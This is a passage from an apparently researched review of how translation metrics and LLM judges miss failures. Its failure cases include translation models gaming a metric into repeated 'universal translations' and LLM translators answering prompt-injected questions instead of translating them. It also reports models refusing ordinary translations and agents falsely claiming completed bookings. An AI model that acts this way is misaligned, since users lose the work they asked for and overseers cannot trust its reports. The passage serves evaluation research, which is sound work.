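| Another noun in place of one noun | 0.320 | 0.347 |
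| The untranslated source | 0.593 | 1.449 |
| An unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

A wrong noun lowered the score at least five times as much as a wrong number did, although a wrong date or dose can do more harm. The gap remained when Amrhein and Sennrich compared the altered texts with human references instead of the random candidates.

In the bottom row, COMET gave its largest penalty to a sentence unrelated to the source or the candidates, so it certainly makes some comparison. It seems to compare general content much better than details. That would be enough to catch output on the wrong subject, but a model that answers a question when asked to translate it usually stays on the subject, so COMET could miss the error.

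Amrhein and Sennrich tried training COMET on more examples of the errors it misses. They altered numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered their ratings by a fixed penalty, and added them to the roughly 640,000 original examples. A small penalty slightly narrowed the gap between COMET's sensitivity to errors in nouns and in numbers. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same errors in nouns, but changing a single digit still lowered the score too little. When the retrained model was used to choose translations, they contained fewer of these errors than before, but it still did worse than chrF in three of four comparisons. Adding more artificial examples didn't help.

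Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder is the source of the problem. If it learned to represent 1970 and 1980 almost identically before any training on ratings, the scoring layers have little basis for telling them apart. Retraining changed the models' average agreement with human ratings of translation systems by no more than 0.006, so anyone relying only on this usual measure would have missed both the blind spot and its partial repair.

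These results concern two COMET models from 2020 and 2021 and one language pair, so they are not evidence that a 2026 judge misreads dates. The limit of the usual tests still applies.

### Sentences that score well against any reference

Choosing among 100 candidates applies mild pressure to a metric. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied more by training translation models to raise their scores on a metric. They used minimum risk training, in which the model proposes several translations ŷ of a source x (12 in this case), and a loss Δ measures how badly each one scores against the reference y. Training then reduces the expected loss,

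R = Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

so the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the metric likes. Yan and colleagues did this with six metrics in six translation directions.

One of the six was BLEURT, a trained scorer that compares the output with the reference and never receives the source. In English-to-German translation, training raised BLEURT's score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The model had largely stopped translating. It produced the same garbled German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386, together 36% of the test set. BLEURT gave the first review 0.87 when the reference was a bare number, 0.90 when it was a single letter, and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing somebody sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations.

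BLEURT scored this kind of output as if it had no reference to compare it with, although it was given one. A user who asked for a contract in German would have received a hotel review with a high score. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed similarly. The translation model trained on BARTScore learned to repeat the name of a holiday island.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel reviews to the training data. The English-German corpus contains many of them, so the translation model could easily start producing them. BLEURT's training data also came from translation corpora, supplemented by a lot of artificially generated text, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this made it tolerant of the same common patterns. They blame BARTScore's method, which gives a high probability to easily predicted text such as a repeated word. Both explanations are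 plausible, but Yan and colleagues didn't test them, for instance by removing the hotel reviews and training again.

The other metrics were more robust. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15% in English-to-German translation, but it raised the scores from UniTE, another trained scorer, and produced no universal translations. COMET's access to the source can't fully explain this, since a version of UniTE that received only the output and the reference also remained stable. Even BLEURT caused no collapse in translation into English. So using a neural network as a judge doesn't by itself lead to universal translations, which depend on the metric and the language. Neither BLEURT nor BARTScore was among the 48 judges in the 2025 shared task.

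Combining metrics also prevented the collapse. When Yan and colleagues trained on the combined score of BLEURT and BERTScore, or of BLEURT and COMET, the repeated sentences disappeared. BLEURT presumably still gave the hotel review a high score, but with the second metric added, the model no longer gained by producing it. The approach depends on the two metrics having different flaws, and Yan and colleagues note that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

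### Attempts to repair the metrics

Developers have since tried to build the missing sensitivity into the scorers. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) observed that BLEU and chrF are crude but react when a number changes. They added this information to COMET in three ways. The simplest was a weighted average of the three scores. Another fed the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET's network as extra inputs. The most detailed aligned the output with the reference piece by piece, labelled each piece of the output "OK" or "BAD" depending on whether it matched, and gave COMET the labels along with the text.

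On DEMETR, a challenge set of 31,000 English translations, each paired with a copy containing one deliberate error, the original COMET preferred the correct version in 93.7% of cases. Training it on artificial errors, as Amrhein and Sennrich did, left this at 93.7%, while the piece-by-piece labels raised it to 96.2%, removing about two fifths of COMET's mistakes. For critical errors, the labels raised the score less, from 95.8% to 96.5%, and feeding in the BLEU and chrF scores did slightly better, at 97.0%.

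These are real improvements, but they require a reference, which is missing for live translations and other new work. The test is also easier than deciding whether a single output should pass, because it always includes a correct version of the same sentence for comparison.

Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25, which can work without a reference translation, on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google. Its artificial training examples include fluent but unrelated texts, and many of the examples carry the maximum penalty of 25. This directly trains the scorer to give the lowest mark even to some well-written text. The input specifies the two languages and, where it matters, the country, so the scorer can in principle distinguish a request for Egyptian Arabic from one for Standard Arabic.

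The 2025 results suggest these measures helped only somewhat. MetricX-25 scored 0.530 at segment level, clearly above sentinel-cand's 0.494. But its mean F1 for catastrophic translations was 38.8%, almost the same as sentinel-cand's 38.5%, and a version specialised for work without references reached 41.3%. Juraska and colleagues don't report how the scorer would have done without the artificial examples, so how much the examples contributed is unknown. They also tried adding written instructions about the assessment task to the input, but these made no difference apart from a possible benefit in the first few steps of training. Telling a judge its task therefore doesn't ensure that its scores will depend on that task.

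## Whether translation metrics notice that no translation was made

Users don't get the translation they asked for when a system returns an empty line, a sentence about something else or text in the wrong language. By the optimists' reasoning, a general metric should be most likely to catch failures like these. Researchers have tested this by replacing real translations with bad output, and by searching for the rare cases in which a translation system produced such output on its own.

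### Empty lines and unrelated sentences

Zouhar and colleagues scored the output of Online-A, one of the systems in the 2023 WMT competition, with COMET-22 and the reference-free COMETKiwi, which both score from 0 to 1. They then scored three altered versions of the file. The first had every line emptied. The second replaced the translations with human-written sentences from the previous year's test, which were fluent but unrelated to the source. The third used the same sentences with their words shuffled.

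| Average score | COMET-22, English to German | COMET-22, German to English | COMETKiwi, English to German | COMETKiwi, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-A's translations | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Fluent unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentences, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

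COMET-22's average score fell by more than half in every case, so a system that returned only blanks would almost certainly finish last in a ranking. This supports the view that automated judges can detect an abandoned task. But none of the averages came near the 0 that a human rater should give. COMETKiwi scored a blank well above an unrelated sentence for German to English, but reversed that order for English to German. One could defend scoring the blank higher because it misleads nobody, but COMETKiwi did so in only one direction.

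Zouhar and colleagues also counted how often a real translation scored lower than an empty line for the same source. COMETKiwi did worst on German to English, where this happened with 8 of 550 translations (1.5%). Across all eight translation directions, it happened with 21 of 12,861 translations for COMET-22 and 25 of 12,861 for COMETKiwi, or roughly one in 600 and one in 500. They don't report how good those translations were, so a few may have deserved their low scores.

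These counts somewhat overstate how well the metrics detect blanks, because an operator with a fixed threshold has to compare outputs for different sources, and the scores for blanks varied widely with the source. When COMETKiwi scored translations into English, the scores for blanks noticeably overlapped those for real translations, so no threshold could catch every blank without also flagging some real translations.

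### Why an empty line gets a positive score

BLEU gives an empty translation a score of 0 because it has no words to match, but COMET does not do this automatically. COMET's encoder adds markers to the beginning and end of every text, so even an empty one produces a vector that COMET can score. COMET learned from ratings of real translations, so its training did not teach it to score such an unfamiliar input near 0. Empty translations are all identical, so any variation in their scores must come from the source and the reference.

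When the output is empty, COMETKiwi, like sentinel-src, has little input besides the source, so its score probably reflects how highly people rated translations of similar sentences.

Two further experiments by Zouhar and colleagues show how closely COMET's scores follow the human ratings it was trained on. When they retrained it without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples, its average score for the same English-to-German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. They also trained a version on translations that each began with the year of their WMT competition. Human ratings had averaged 0.721 in 2019 and 0.749 in 2021. This version gave the test translations an average score of 0.737 when they were all labelled "2019" and 0.749 when they were all labelled "2021".

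Newer metrics still differ in how they score empty outputs. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested five entries to the 2025 WMT task on 40 Japanese-to-Chinese items, each with a normal source and an empty output. The sources were ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten passages of at least a sentence. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability that Google's Gemma 3 model assigns to it, gave every empty output the same very low score. The entry mr7.2.1, a larger Gemma 3 model with a grading prompt, gave most empty outputs very low scores but scored some of those for longer passages in the top half of its range. MetricX-25's scores were around the middle of its range, although its developers had trained it on artificial examples of missing content.

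Knowles and colleagues also reversed the test by pairing an empty source with a non-empty output. This time mr7.2.1 gave all 40 items a score of 0, while UvA-MT gave some of the longer texts scores near the middle of the range for real translations. A metric that handles one kind of failure well may therefore handle the reverse badly. The test is too small to rank the metrics, with 40 items in one language pair, but it shows that they treat blanks differently.

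In another part of *MSLC25*, even an average score didn't reveal the problem. Knowles and colleagues saved a Japanese-to-Chinese translation model at early stages of training, when it produced repetitive nonsense, and at later stages, when its output was passable. UvA-MT rated the worst version about as highly as the strong systems in that year's competition. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some trouble ranking the weakest versions. Like BARTScore, UvA-MT may overrate predictable text, though Knowles and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the metrics scored the weak systems' output as whole documents and the competitors' output in shorter pieces.

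### Output in the wrong language

A faithful translation into the wrong language preserves the meaning but ignores the assigned language. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by taking English texts that Online-A had translated into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, swapping the translations between languages, and scoring them with COMET-22 against references in the requested language.

| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
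|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET-22 mostly rewards preserved meaning, regardless of the output language. Delivering Ukrainian instead of Russian lowered the score by only 0.056. That small penalty might be defensible because the languages are related and a Russian reader could follow some of the text. But a Chinese translation also scored higher than an unrelated Russian sentence, although neither would help someone who reads only Russian.

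COMETKiwi scores translations without a reference, so nothing in its input indicates which language was requested, and training cannot make it reliably penalise the wrong one. Suppose one user asks for an English sentence in Ukrainian, another asks for it in Russian, and both receive the same Ukrainian translation. COMETKiwi's inputs are identical in the two cases, so if it correctly gives the first user's translation a high score, it must give the second user's the same score. Zouhar and colleagues left COMETKiwi out of this test for that reason.

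Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a much larger challenge set, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a good and an incorrect translation of the same source. In the wrong-language category, the good one is a machine translation into the requested language and the incorrect one is a human translation into a similar language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. The measure is

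τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the metric scores the good translation higher, and D is the number in which it doesn't, including ties. A τ of 0 means that the metric got half the pairs right.

COMET-22 scored −0.318 and COMETKiwi −0.359, so each was right in only about a third of pairs. The much simpler chrF scored 0.691, which means it was right in about 85% of pairs, because Catalan shares fewer runs of letters with a Spanish reference than Spanish does. When Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with the next year's metrics, the mean score over all metrics fell from 0.075 to −0.069. One version of MetricX-23 that doesn't use references scored −0.712, failing on six pairs in seven. GEMBA-MQM, the GPT-4 judge, scored −0.150, close to the −0.113 of a baseline that assigned random scores. The judge's coarse scale may have produced many ties, which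 count against it.

This test is hard by design. The human translation is in the wrong language but may well be better than the machine translation in every other way, and Amrhein and colleagues expected metrics without references to prefer it. That may also explain why, where developers had entered the same metric in several sizes, the larger versions did worse. With increasing size, COMETKiwi fell from −0.307 to −0.380 and then −0.537, XCOMET fell from −0.367 to −0.507, and the 2022 version of MetricX trained on DA ratings alone fell from 0.521 to 0.250. A larger encoder is presumably better at recognising the same meaning in different languages, and so more likely to reward a good translation into the wrong language. These results contradict the optimists' expectation that more capable judges will notice abandonment, at least for trained scorers that aren't told what the assignment was.

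The overall *ACES* score hides this weakness. Amrhein and colleagues gave wrong-language and untranslated output a fifth of the weight of mistranslations, partly because language-identification tools can detect such output. COMETKiwi therefore ranked first overall in 2023 despite its poor result on wrong-language output.

Untranslated output is easier to detect when a reference is available. In one *ACES* test, the incorrect translation is a copy of the source sentence. In 2022, most reference-based metrics scored the real translation above the copy in nearly all cases, because a real translation resembles the reference more. Some metrics without references almost always scored the copy higher, because they rely on the similarity between the source and the output, which is greatest when the two are identical. COMETKiwi was an exception and usually scored the real translation higher. Many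 of the 2023 metrics without references did better than their predecessors, though some still scored the copy higher almost every time.

*MSLC25* provides a more recent test of wrong-language output. For each of 18 Japanese-to-Chinese segments, the metrics scored two bad outputs, one entirely in English and one mixing English with Chinese. COMETKiwi and UvA-MT each scored the all-English text higher in 17 of 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. mr7.2.1 and all the baseline metrics that use references scored the mixed text higher every time.

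Eighteen segments is a small sample, but coin flips would produce 17 or more out of 18 only about once in 14,000 attempts. It's less clear what the result means. Human translators had made both the Japanese source and the Chinese reference from the English texts, so the English was natural and complete, and it isn't obvious how a judge should score a mixture. Still, Knowles and colleagues find it surprising that a metric would favour a text with no Chinese at all. MetricX-25's result is the most informative because its input names the requested language, yet its scores evidently didn't depend much on that language.

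Knowles and colleagues also changed the assignment while keeping the output fixed. They took 20 English sentences in British and American spelling and submitted them with the requested language labelled as English, British English or American English. Changing the label did not change which spelling any metric scored higher. This is only weak evidence that judges ignore the assignment, because spelling is trivial compared with abandoning the task and some of the metrics cannot take the label as input.

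LLM judges can be told in their prompt which language was requested. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes fluent output in the wrong language as a common pitfall for metrics that don't use reference translations, so the prompt for its GEMBA judge named the target language. Some wrong-language systems passed the organisers' screening that year, but the screening combined several metrics, so this doesn't prove that the prompt failed. Knowles and colleagues report no results for GPT-4.1 or Claude 4.

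### Translations detached from their source

Swapped files and deleted lines are artificial, and real failures may look different. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for real ones in the output of a German-to-English translation model. They ran the model on about 1.3 million sentences kept out of its training, used a range of detectors to flag suspicious translations, and had professional translators label 3,415 of them. The translators judged 60% to be correct and 294 to be hallucinations, meaning output detached from its source. Of these, 118 were fully detached. One German sentence invited guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

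Each scoring method flagged roughly the worst 0.4% of translations by its own measure. COMET with a reference and even chrF easily found the fully detached ones, which are fluent but have nothing to do with the source. These are the worst failures for somebody relying on the translation. COMET-QE, an early version of COMET that works without a reference, missed almost all of them, although it matched COMET at finding ordinary translation errors. It also did well at detecting hallucinations in which the model repeats the same phrase over and over.

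This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger errors are easier to detect. Guerreiro and colleagues think the most likely reason is that quality estimation models saw too few terrible translations in training, as the sceptics would also predict.

The best detector without a reference was the translation model's own confidence,

(1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

which averages, over the L pieces of the output y, the log of the probability that the model gave each piece given the source x and the pieces before it. It did about as well as COMET with a reference. It costs nothing extra to compute, but an outside judge that sees only the text doesn't have these probabilities.

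COMET-QE was still useful for choosing among translations of the same sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that the confidence measure had flagged, had the model produce ten alternatives for each, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. A metric can therefore make this choice well even when its scores are too unreliable to flag a single bad output. Similarly, average scores can fall steeply while individual scores still overlap.

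The study covers only one small translation model and one language pair, and a hallucination that none of the detectors flagged would never have reached the translators. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold. Its dataset, which has 2,865 examples according to *OTTAWA* (2024), separates small, partial and full hallucinations. LaBSE, a model that measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning, was among the best detectors that use only the text. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) had already found that such similarity scores beat signals from inside the translation model on the German-to-English data. A detector that measures only whether two texts match in meaning may therefore detect hallucinations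 better than one trained to grade translation quality.

LLM judges are also promising. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, found that they matched or beat earlier detectors without special training, but their advantage was smaller for languages with little training data. Results depend heavily on the model. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, asked open models which of two translations contained something the source didn't support. In three of four translation directions, the better of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B beat a small model trained to recognise logical entailment. A EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse than both. The errors were mostly subtle, such as a changed name or an added negation,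 so the test provides little evidence about how well these models detect fully detached output.

Translation failures are changing as LLMs replace dedicated translation models. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reports on a 2025 study whose researchers argue that many models have near-zero hallucination rates on existing benchmarks only because those benchmarks are too easy. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), the superfluous text that LLMs produce is often perfectly fluent and only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect than repetition. A similarity score would probably fall sharply for an unrelated remark about hotel staff, but much less for a correct translation with an invented sentence at the end.

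## Whether judges notice that a different task was done

When a model answers a question instead of translating it, the output can still be fluent, on the right subject and in the requested language. The same is true of a text that begins as a translation and then departs from the source. Refusals are fluent too, but most make clear that no translation follows.

### Questions answered instead of translated

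*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) points out that LLMs, unlike dedicated translation systems, are built to follow instructions. An LLM can therefore mistake a question in the source text for a request for an answer.

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested how often this happens. They extended their earlier study, the source of the example about banned films, to the systems and language pairs of WMT24. They used questions from TruthfulQA, which people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In the plain condition, each system received only the question to translate. In five others, it also received text meant to make it answer the question instead, a technique called prompt injection. The simplest was a short direct instruction. Others imitated a change of task, some with an example question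 and answer. A system that kept to its assignment would translate everything, including the added text.

Miceli-Barone and Sun used several detectors to find out what each system had done:

- A punctuation rule checks whether the output ends in a question mark, as a translated question should.
- Two overlap comparisons, one with BLEU and one with chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), test whether the output is closer to a reference translation than to a list of right and wrong answers.
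- A language-identification program checks the output language.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels the output a translation, an answer or something else.

The table shows the averages over all language pairs for the plain questions and the direct instruction. The translation-tuned LLMs are language models trained further on translation, and the online services are unnamed commercial translators.

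| Systems and input | Ends in a question mark | Right language | Closer to the translation (chrF++) | Judge: translation | Judge: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs, plain question | 98% | 99% | 93% | 92% | 6% |
| General LLMs, direct instruction | 62% | 73% | 63% | 48% | 46% |
| Translation-tuned LLMs, plain question | 98% | 99% | 93% | 93% | 6% |
| Translation-tuned LLMs, direct instruction | 95% | 100% | 74% | 65% | 26% |
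| Online services, plain question | 100% | 99% | 93% | 91% | 7% |
| Online services, direct instruction | 94% | 100% | 98% | 76% | 14% |

All the detectors found that the direct instruction led many of the general LLMs to abandon the task, but their results differ for the translation-tuned ones. All of the translation-tuned models' outputs were in the right language and 95% ended in a question mark, yet the judge labelled 26% of them answers. At least 21% of the outputs therefore ended in a question mark and were still labelled answers. A model could answer a question and then ask one of its own, but it seems unlikely that four in five answers ended that way.

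The chrF++ comparison doesn't settle whether the judge can tell answers from translations. For the translation-tuned models, 26% of outputs were no closer to the translation than to the answers. That matches the share the judge labelled as answers, but they may not be the same outputs. For the online services, only 2% of outputs were no closer to the translation, while the judge labelled 14% as answers.

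The plain questions give some idea of how often the judge raises false alarms. It labelled 6% of those outputs as answers, although nothing in the input asked for one. Some systems may really have answered, but the results for individual languages make that unlikely in most cases. When Online-A, a commercial service, translated the questions into Russian, 99.8% of its outputs ended in a question mark, yet the judge labelled 4.2% as answers. It labelled none of the service's German translations of the same questions as answers. GPT-4's translations show the same pattern, with 3.5% labelled as answers in Russian and 0.1% in German. The judge's false-alarm rate apparently depends on the language. Since the average over all language pairs was 6%, the rate was probably above 6% for some of them.

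Allowing for false alarms at this rate doesn't remove the disagreement about the translation-tuned models. Suppose the judge caught every real answer and mislabelled 6% of everything else. If the true share of answers is p, the judge would report

p + 0.06 × (1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.26 gives p of about 0.21, which is still four times the share of outputs without a question mark. So either many real answers ended in question marks, or the added text made the judge err more often than it did on plain questions.

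One of the more elaborate versions, whose input included an example question with its answer, supports the second explanation. Online-B, another commercial service, reached a BLEU score of 85 against the reference translations from English to Russian, so its outputs matched them almost word for word. The judge labelled none of these outputs as translations and 74% of them as answers. A faithful translation of that input contains an answer because the source contains one. The judge seems to have based its labels on what the output contained without checking whether the source contained the same thing.

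The results of five systems translating from English to Russian under the direct instruction show that the judge was not always the detector at fault.

| System | Ends in a question mark | Right language | Closer to the translation (chrF++) | Judge: translation | Judge: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 | 67.4% | 97.6% | 27.8% | 21.5% | 78.5% |
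| Tower-70B | 99.5% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| Online-B | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| TSU-HITs | 12.4% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 72.1% | 25.7% |

Claude 3 abandoned the task almost every time and seldom wrote in Russian, so every detector caught the failure. GPT-4 mostly wrote in Russian, so the language check missed its failure. Two thirds of GPT-4's outputs also ended in a question mark, but for this model the chrF++ comparison agrees with the judge, so the punctuation rule probably missed many answers.

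For Tower-70B, a translation-tuned model from Unbabel, the judge's labels conflict with the other measures. The judge labelled at least 28% of the model's outputs as answers even though they ended in a question mark and were closer to the translation than to any answer. The punctuation rule raised false alarms on another system, TSU-HITs, which often dropped the question mark even from plain questions.

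A majority vote of the detectors would probably beat any one of them, but nobody knows by how much. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that no single detector is always right. For reasons of time and money, they did not have people check the labels, so the judge's recall and precision are unknown. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well do better.

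Several of the detectors would be of little use outside this test. The punctuation rule works because every source is known to contain a question, and the overlap comparisons need a list of likely answers. An operator translating customers' emails can't assume that every email contains a question and has no list of likely answers.

QE models need neither, so their scores for the answers would be more informative. Miceli-Barone and Sun didn't compute any, and there appears to be no other published test of QE models on answered questions. COMET tends to track general content more closely than details, which suggests that an answer repeating most of the question's words would get a middling score. That is a guess, but it would be easy to test because the outputs are public.

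### Translations that drift away from the source

Shaomu Tan and three colleagues built CoDrift, a challenge set specifically for drift, for the 2025 WMT shared task. It has 3,326 items in three language pairs. Each item begins as a faithful translation and then continues with fluent text that has no basis in the source. For example, a German sentence saying that the museum opens at nine might be translated as "The museum opens at nine, and visitors can leave their coats by the entrance."

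The team used language models to write several continuations for each source sentence, varying their length and how close they stayed to the subject. This design can separate two explanations for a missed failure. A metric that averages over the whole text should miss a short continuation and catch a long one. A metric that mainly checks the subject should catch a sudden change of topic but miss a long continuation about the same museum.

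The shared task's organisers report that COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy (a scorer trained to reproduce people's choices between two translations) often gave high scores to drifting texts. They give no failure rates and don't say whether length or topic mattered more. So there is good reason to think popular QE models have the blind spot, but its size is unclear from their account.

The way people rate translations may be part of the cause. Under MQM, a rater can mark an invented ending as one major error, which deducts 5 points, while a complete non-translation loses 25. If the drift also replaces part of the source, the rater may deduct another 5 points for the omission. A scorer trained on such ratings could learn to rate a half-abandoned translation as fairly good, so it could match the human ratings closely and still miss drift. Nobody seems to have tested this.

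An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning might do better, because it can go through the text piece by piece. Much of the CoDrift team later built such a judge, described in *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025). Its prompt requires an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness, then a score from 0 to 100. Under accuracy, the prompt lists unsupported additions as something to penalise.

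The team trained Remedy-R on about 60,000 pairs of translations from WMT20. For each pair, the model scored both translations and received the reward

r = r_rank × (1 − βψ)

where r_rank is 1 if the model put the two in the same order as the human raters and 0 if it didn't, ψ measures how far its scores were from the human scores, and β sets how much that distance matters. Without the second factor, scores of 100 and 99 would earn the full reward even if the human scores were 100 and 0. The model would then learn to rank translations without learning how bad the worse one was, and an operator who flags outputs below a fixed score needs to know exactly that.

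Tan and colleagues report that Remedy-R performed well on six kinds of abnormal input, including empty translations, copies of the source, output in the wrong language and unrelated text. The six do not include drift. A good result on unrelated text doesn't imply a good result on drift, because unrelated text is wrong from the first word, while the opening of a drifting text gives a judge real evidence of quality.

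An example in the same paper shows how a reasoning judge might still go wrong. In the English source, the speaker is willing to wait a few days for a purchase so that "some gig worker doesn't have to be worked to the bone". The German translation starts reasonably well but ends with a remark about waiting a few days before the wages expire. Remedy-R's analysis describes this ending as incorrect and nonsensical, and the point about overwork as not clearly conveyed. Remedy-R then gives the translation 65 out of 100.

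The translation is bad, but the model did not abandon the task, so 65 may be a fair score. But an operator who flags everything below 50 would never see the judge's written complaint about the ending. The written analysis may be more useful than the score for detecting drift.

### Refusals and commentary

Refusals seem to affect metric scores. Briakou and colleagues measured the effect by comparing eight language models' average scores on MetricX-23 before and after removing every source text for which any of the models had refused to translate or had added commentary. This removed fewer than 13% of the texts. MetricX-23 scores range from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

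After the texts were removed, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused and commented most often, improved from 2.73 to 1.71 in Czech. It had been in the leading group for two of the eight target languages, and removing the texts raised that to six. GPT-4, which almost never refused or commented, barely changed in Czech, going from 2.34 to 2.36. The removed texts were therefore probably not just harder to translate.

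These figures also allow a rough estimate of the penalty. If 13% of the Czech texts were removed, Gemini's outputs for them must have averaged about 9.6 points, because

0.87 × 1.71 + 0.13 × 9.6 ≈ 2.73

If fewer outputs were removed, the average must have been higher. Some of those outputs were ordinary translations of texts that another model had refused to translate, so Gemini's own refusals and comments probably scored even worse.

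Human ratings moved in the same direction. In German, removing the affected texts improved Gemini's MQM score from 2.20 to 1.36 penalty points and Claude 3.5's from 2.28 to 1.56, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Both the metric and the human ratings therefore indicate that something is wrong with these outputs.

Briakou and colleagues conclude that current evaluation unfairly penalises verbose models. This is convincing when the model adds commentary. In 83% of those cases, the model offered several translations, usually of a short text that could mean more than one thing, and a user might well prefer that to a single guess. The conclusion is less convincing for refusals, where the user gets no translation and a heavy penalty seems right. Because the same metric lowers the score in both cases, an operator who sees a poor score can't tell whether the model refused, offered a helpful choice or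 translated badly.

Briakou and colleagues sorted the outputs with a different kind of judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it three separate prompts, which asked whether an output was a refusal, contained several translations or contained extra commentary. A manual check found that about 90% of the flags were correct, even though the team hadn't refined the prompts. They don't report how many refusals the prompts missed. Still, the LLM judge could sort the outputs when given one specific question at a time, which the quality score could not do.

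The kind of text also matters. About 68% of the refusals were on social media posts and only 3% on news, so a test set of news articles would contain hardly any. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had several models translate four collections of social media and forum posts between English and French or German, with and without detailed style instructions. Every set of instructions included a request to preserve swearing.

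One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused texts that it treated as offensive or harmful, and also some very short ones, such as a lone hashtag. Its highest refusal rate without the style instructions was 3%, on one of the French collections, and adding the instructions raised the rate to as much as 8%. The instructions also mostly lowered its COMET score, by up to 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Nishimwe and colleagues name the refusals as one reason for its poor scores.

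But the refusals can't explain the whole 6-point fall, which occurred on a collection of football tweets where Llama refused at most 4% of requests. Even if every refusal scored 0 and the missing translation would have scored 100, the refusals could lower the average by only 4 points. At least a third of the fall must have come from something else, perhaps from translations that the longer prompt made worse.

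In the same study, missing usernames changed the average COMET score more than a model's refusals did. Gemma 2 9B tended to leave out the lists of usernames at the start of French tweets. When the instructions told it to keep them, its score on that collection rose by about 9 points.

A judge can explain its score only if its output format allows it. In the 2025 shared task, the standard prompt for the general LLMs instructed them to return only a whole number from 0 to 100. It described the bottom of the scale as "a broken or poor translation", which covers a refusal, an answer and a clumsy attempt.

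Some newer prompts are more specific. The prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) has the judge mark each error and its severity before giving a score. If the output is in the wrong language, or the wrong variety of the right language, the judge must mark the whole output as an error and score it 0. The prompt also has a separate rule for text that the translation adds.

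An operator could write similar rules for refusals and for answers. A rule for refusals would probably work well, given how easily Gemini found them. A rule for answers is riskier, because GPT-4o-mini had "answer" as one of its three labels and still applied it to outputs that matched the reference translation almost word for word.

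## Whether judges notice an agent's false claim of completion

An agent can tell a customer that it changed a booking when the database shows no change. Advani tested whether judges notice such false claims and found that none did much better than guessing. Some of that evidence is sound, but some measures something other than whether a judge can detect failure.

### Labelling a claim as false

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's end-state check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

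Two lists of search patterns then sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. The first list covers claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second covers admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or a transfer to a human agent. Runs that matched only the first list counted as false successes (616), those that matched only the second as honest failures (753), and those that matched both or neither as ambiguous (361).

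A human annotator then labelled 200 of the failures, half of each kind, and agreed with the patterns on 183 (91.5%). Advani reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The published counts give a pₑ of about 0.47 and a kappa of 0.84, slightly below the reported figure but still high. The check left out ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of all failures.

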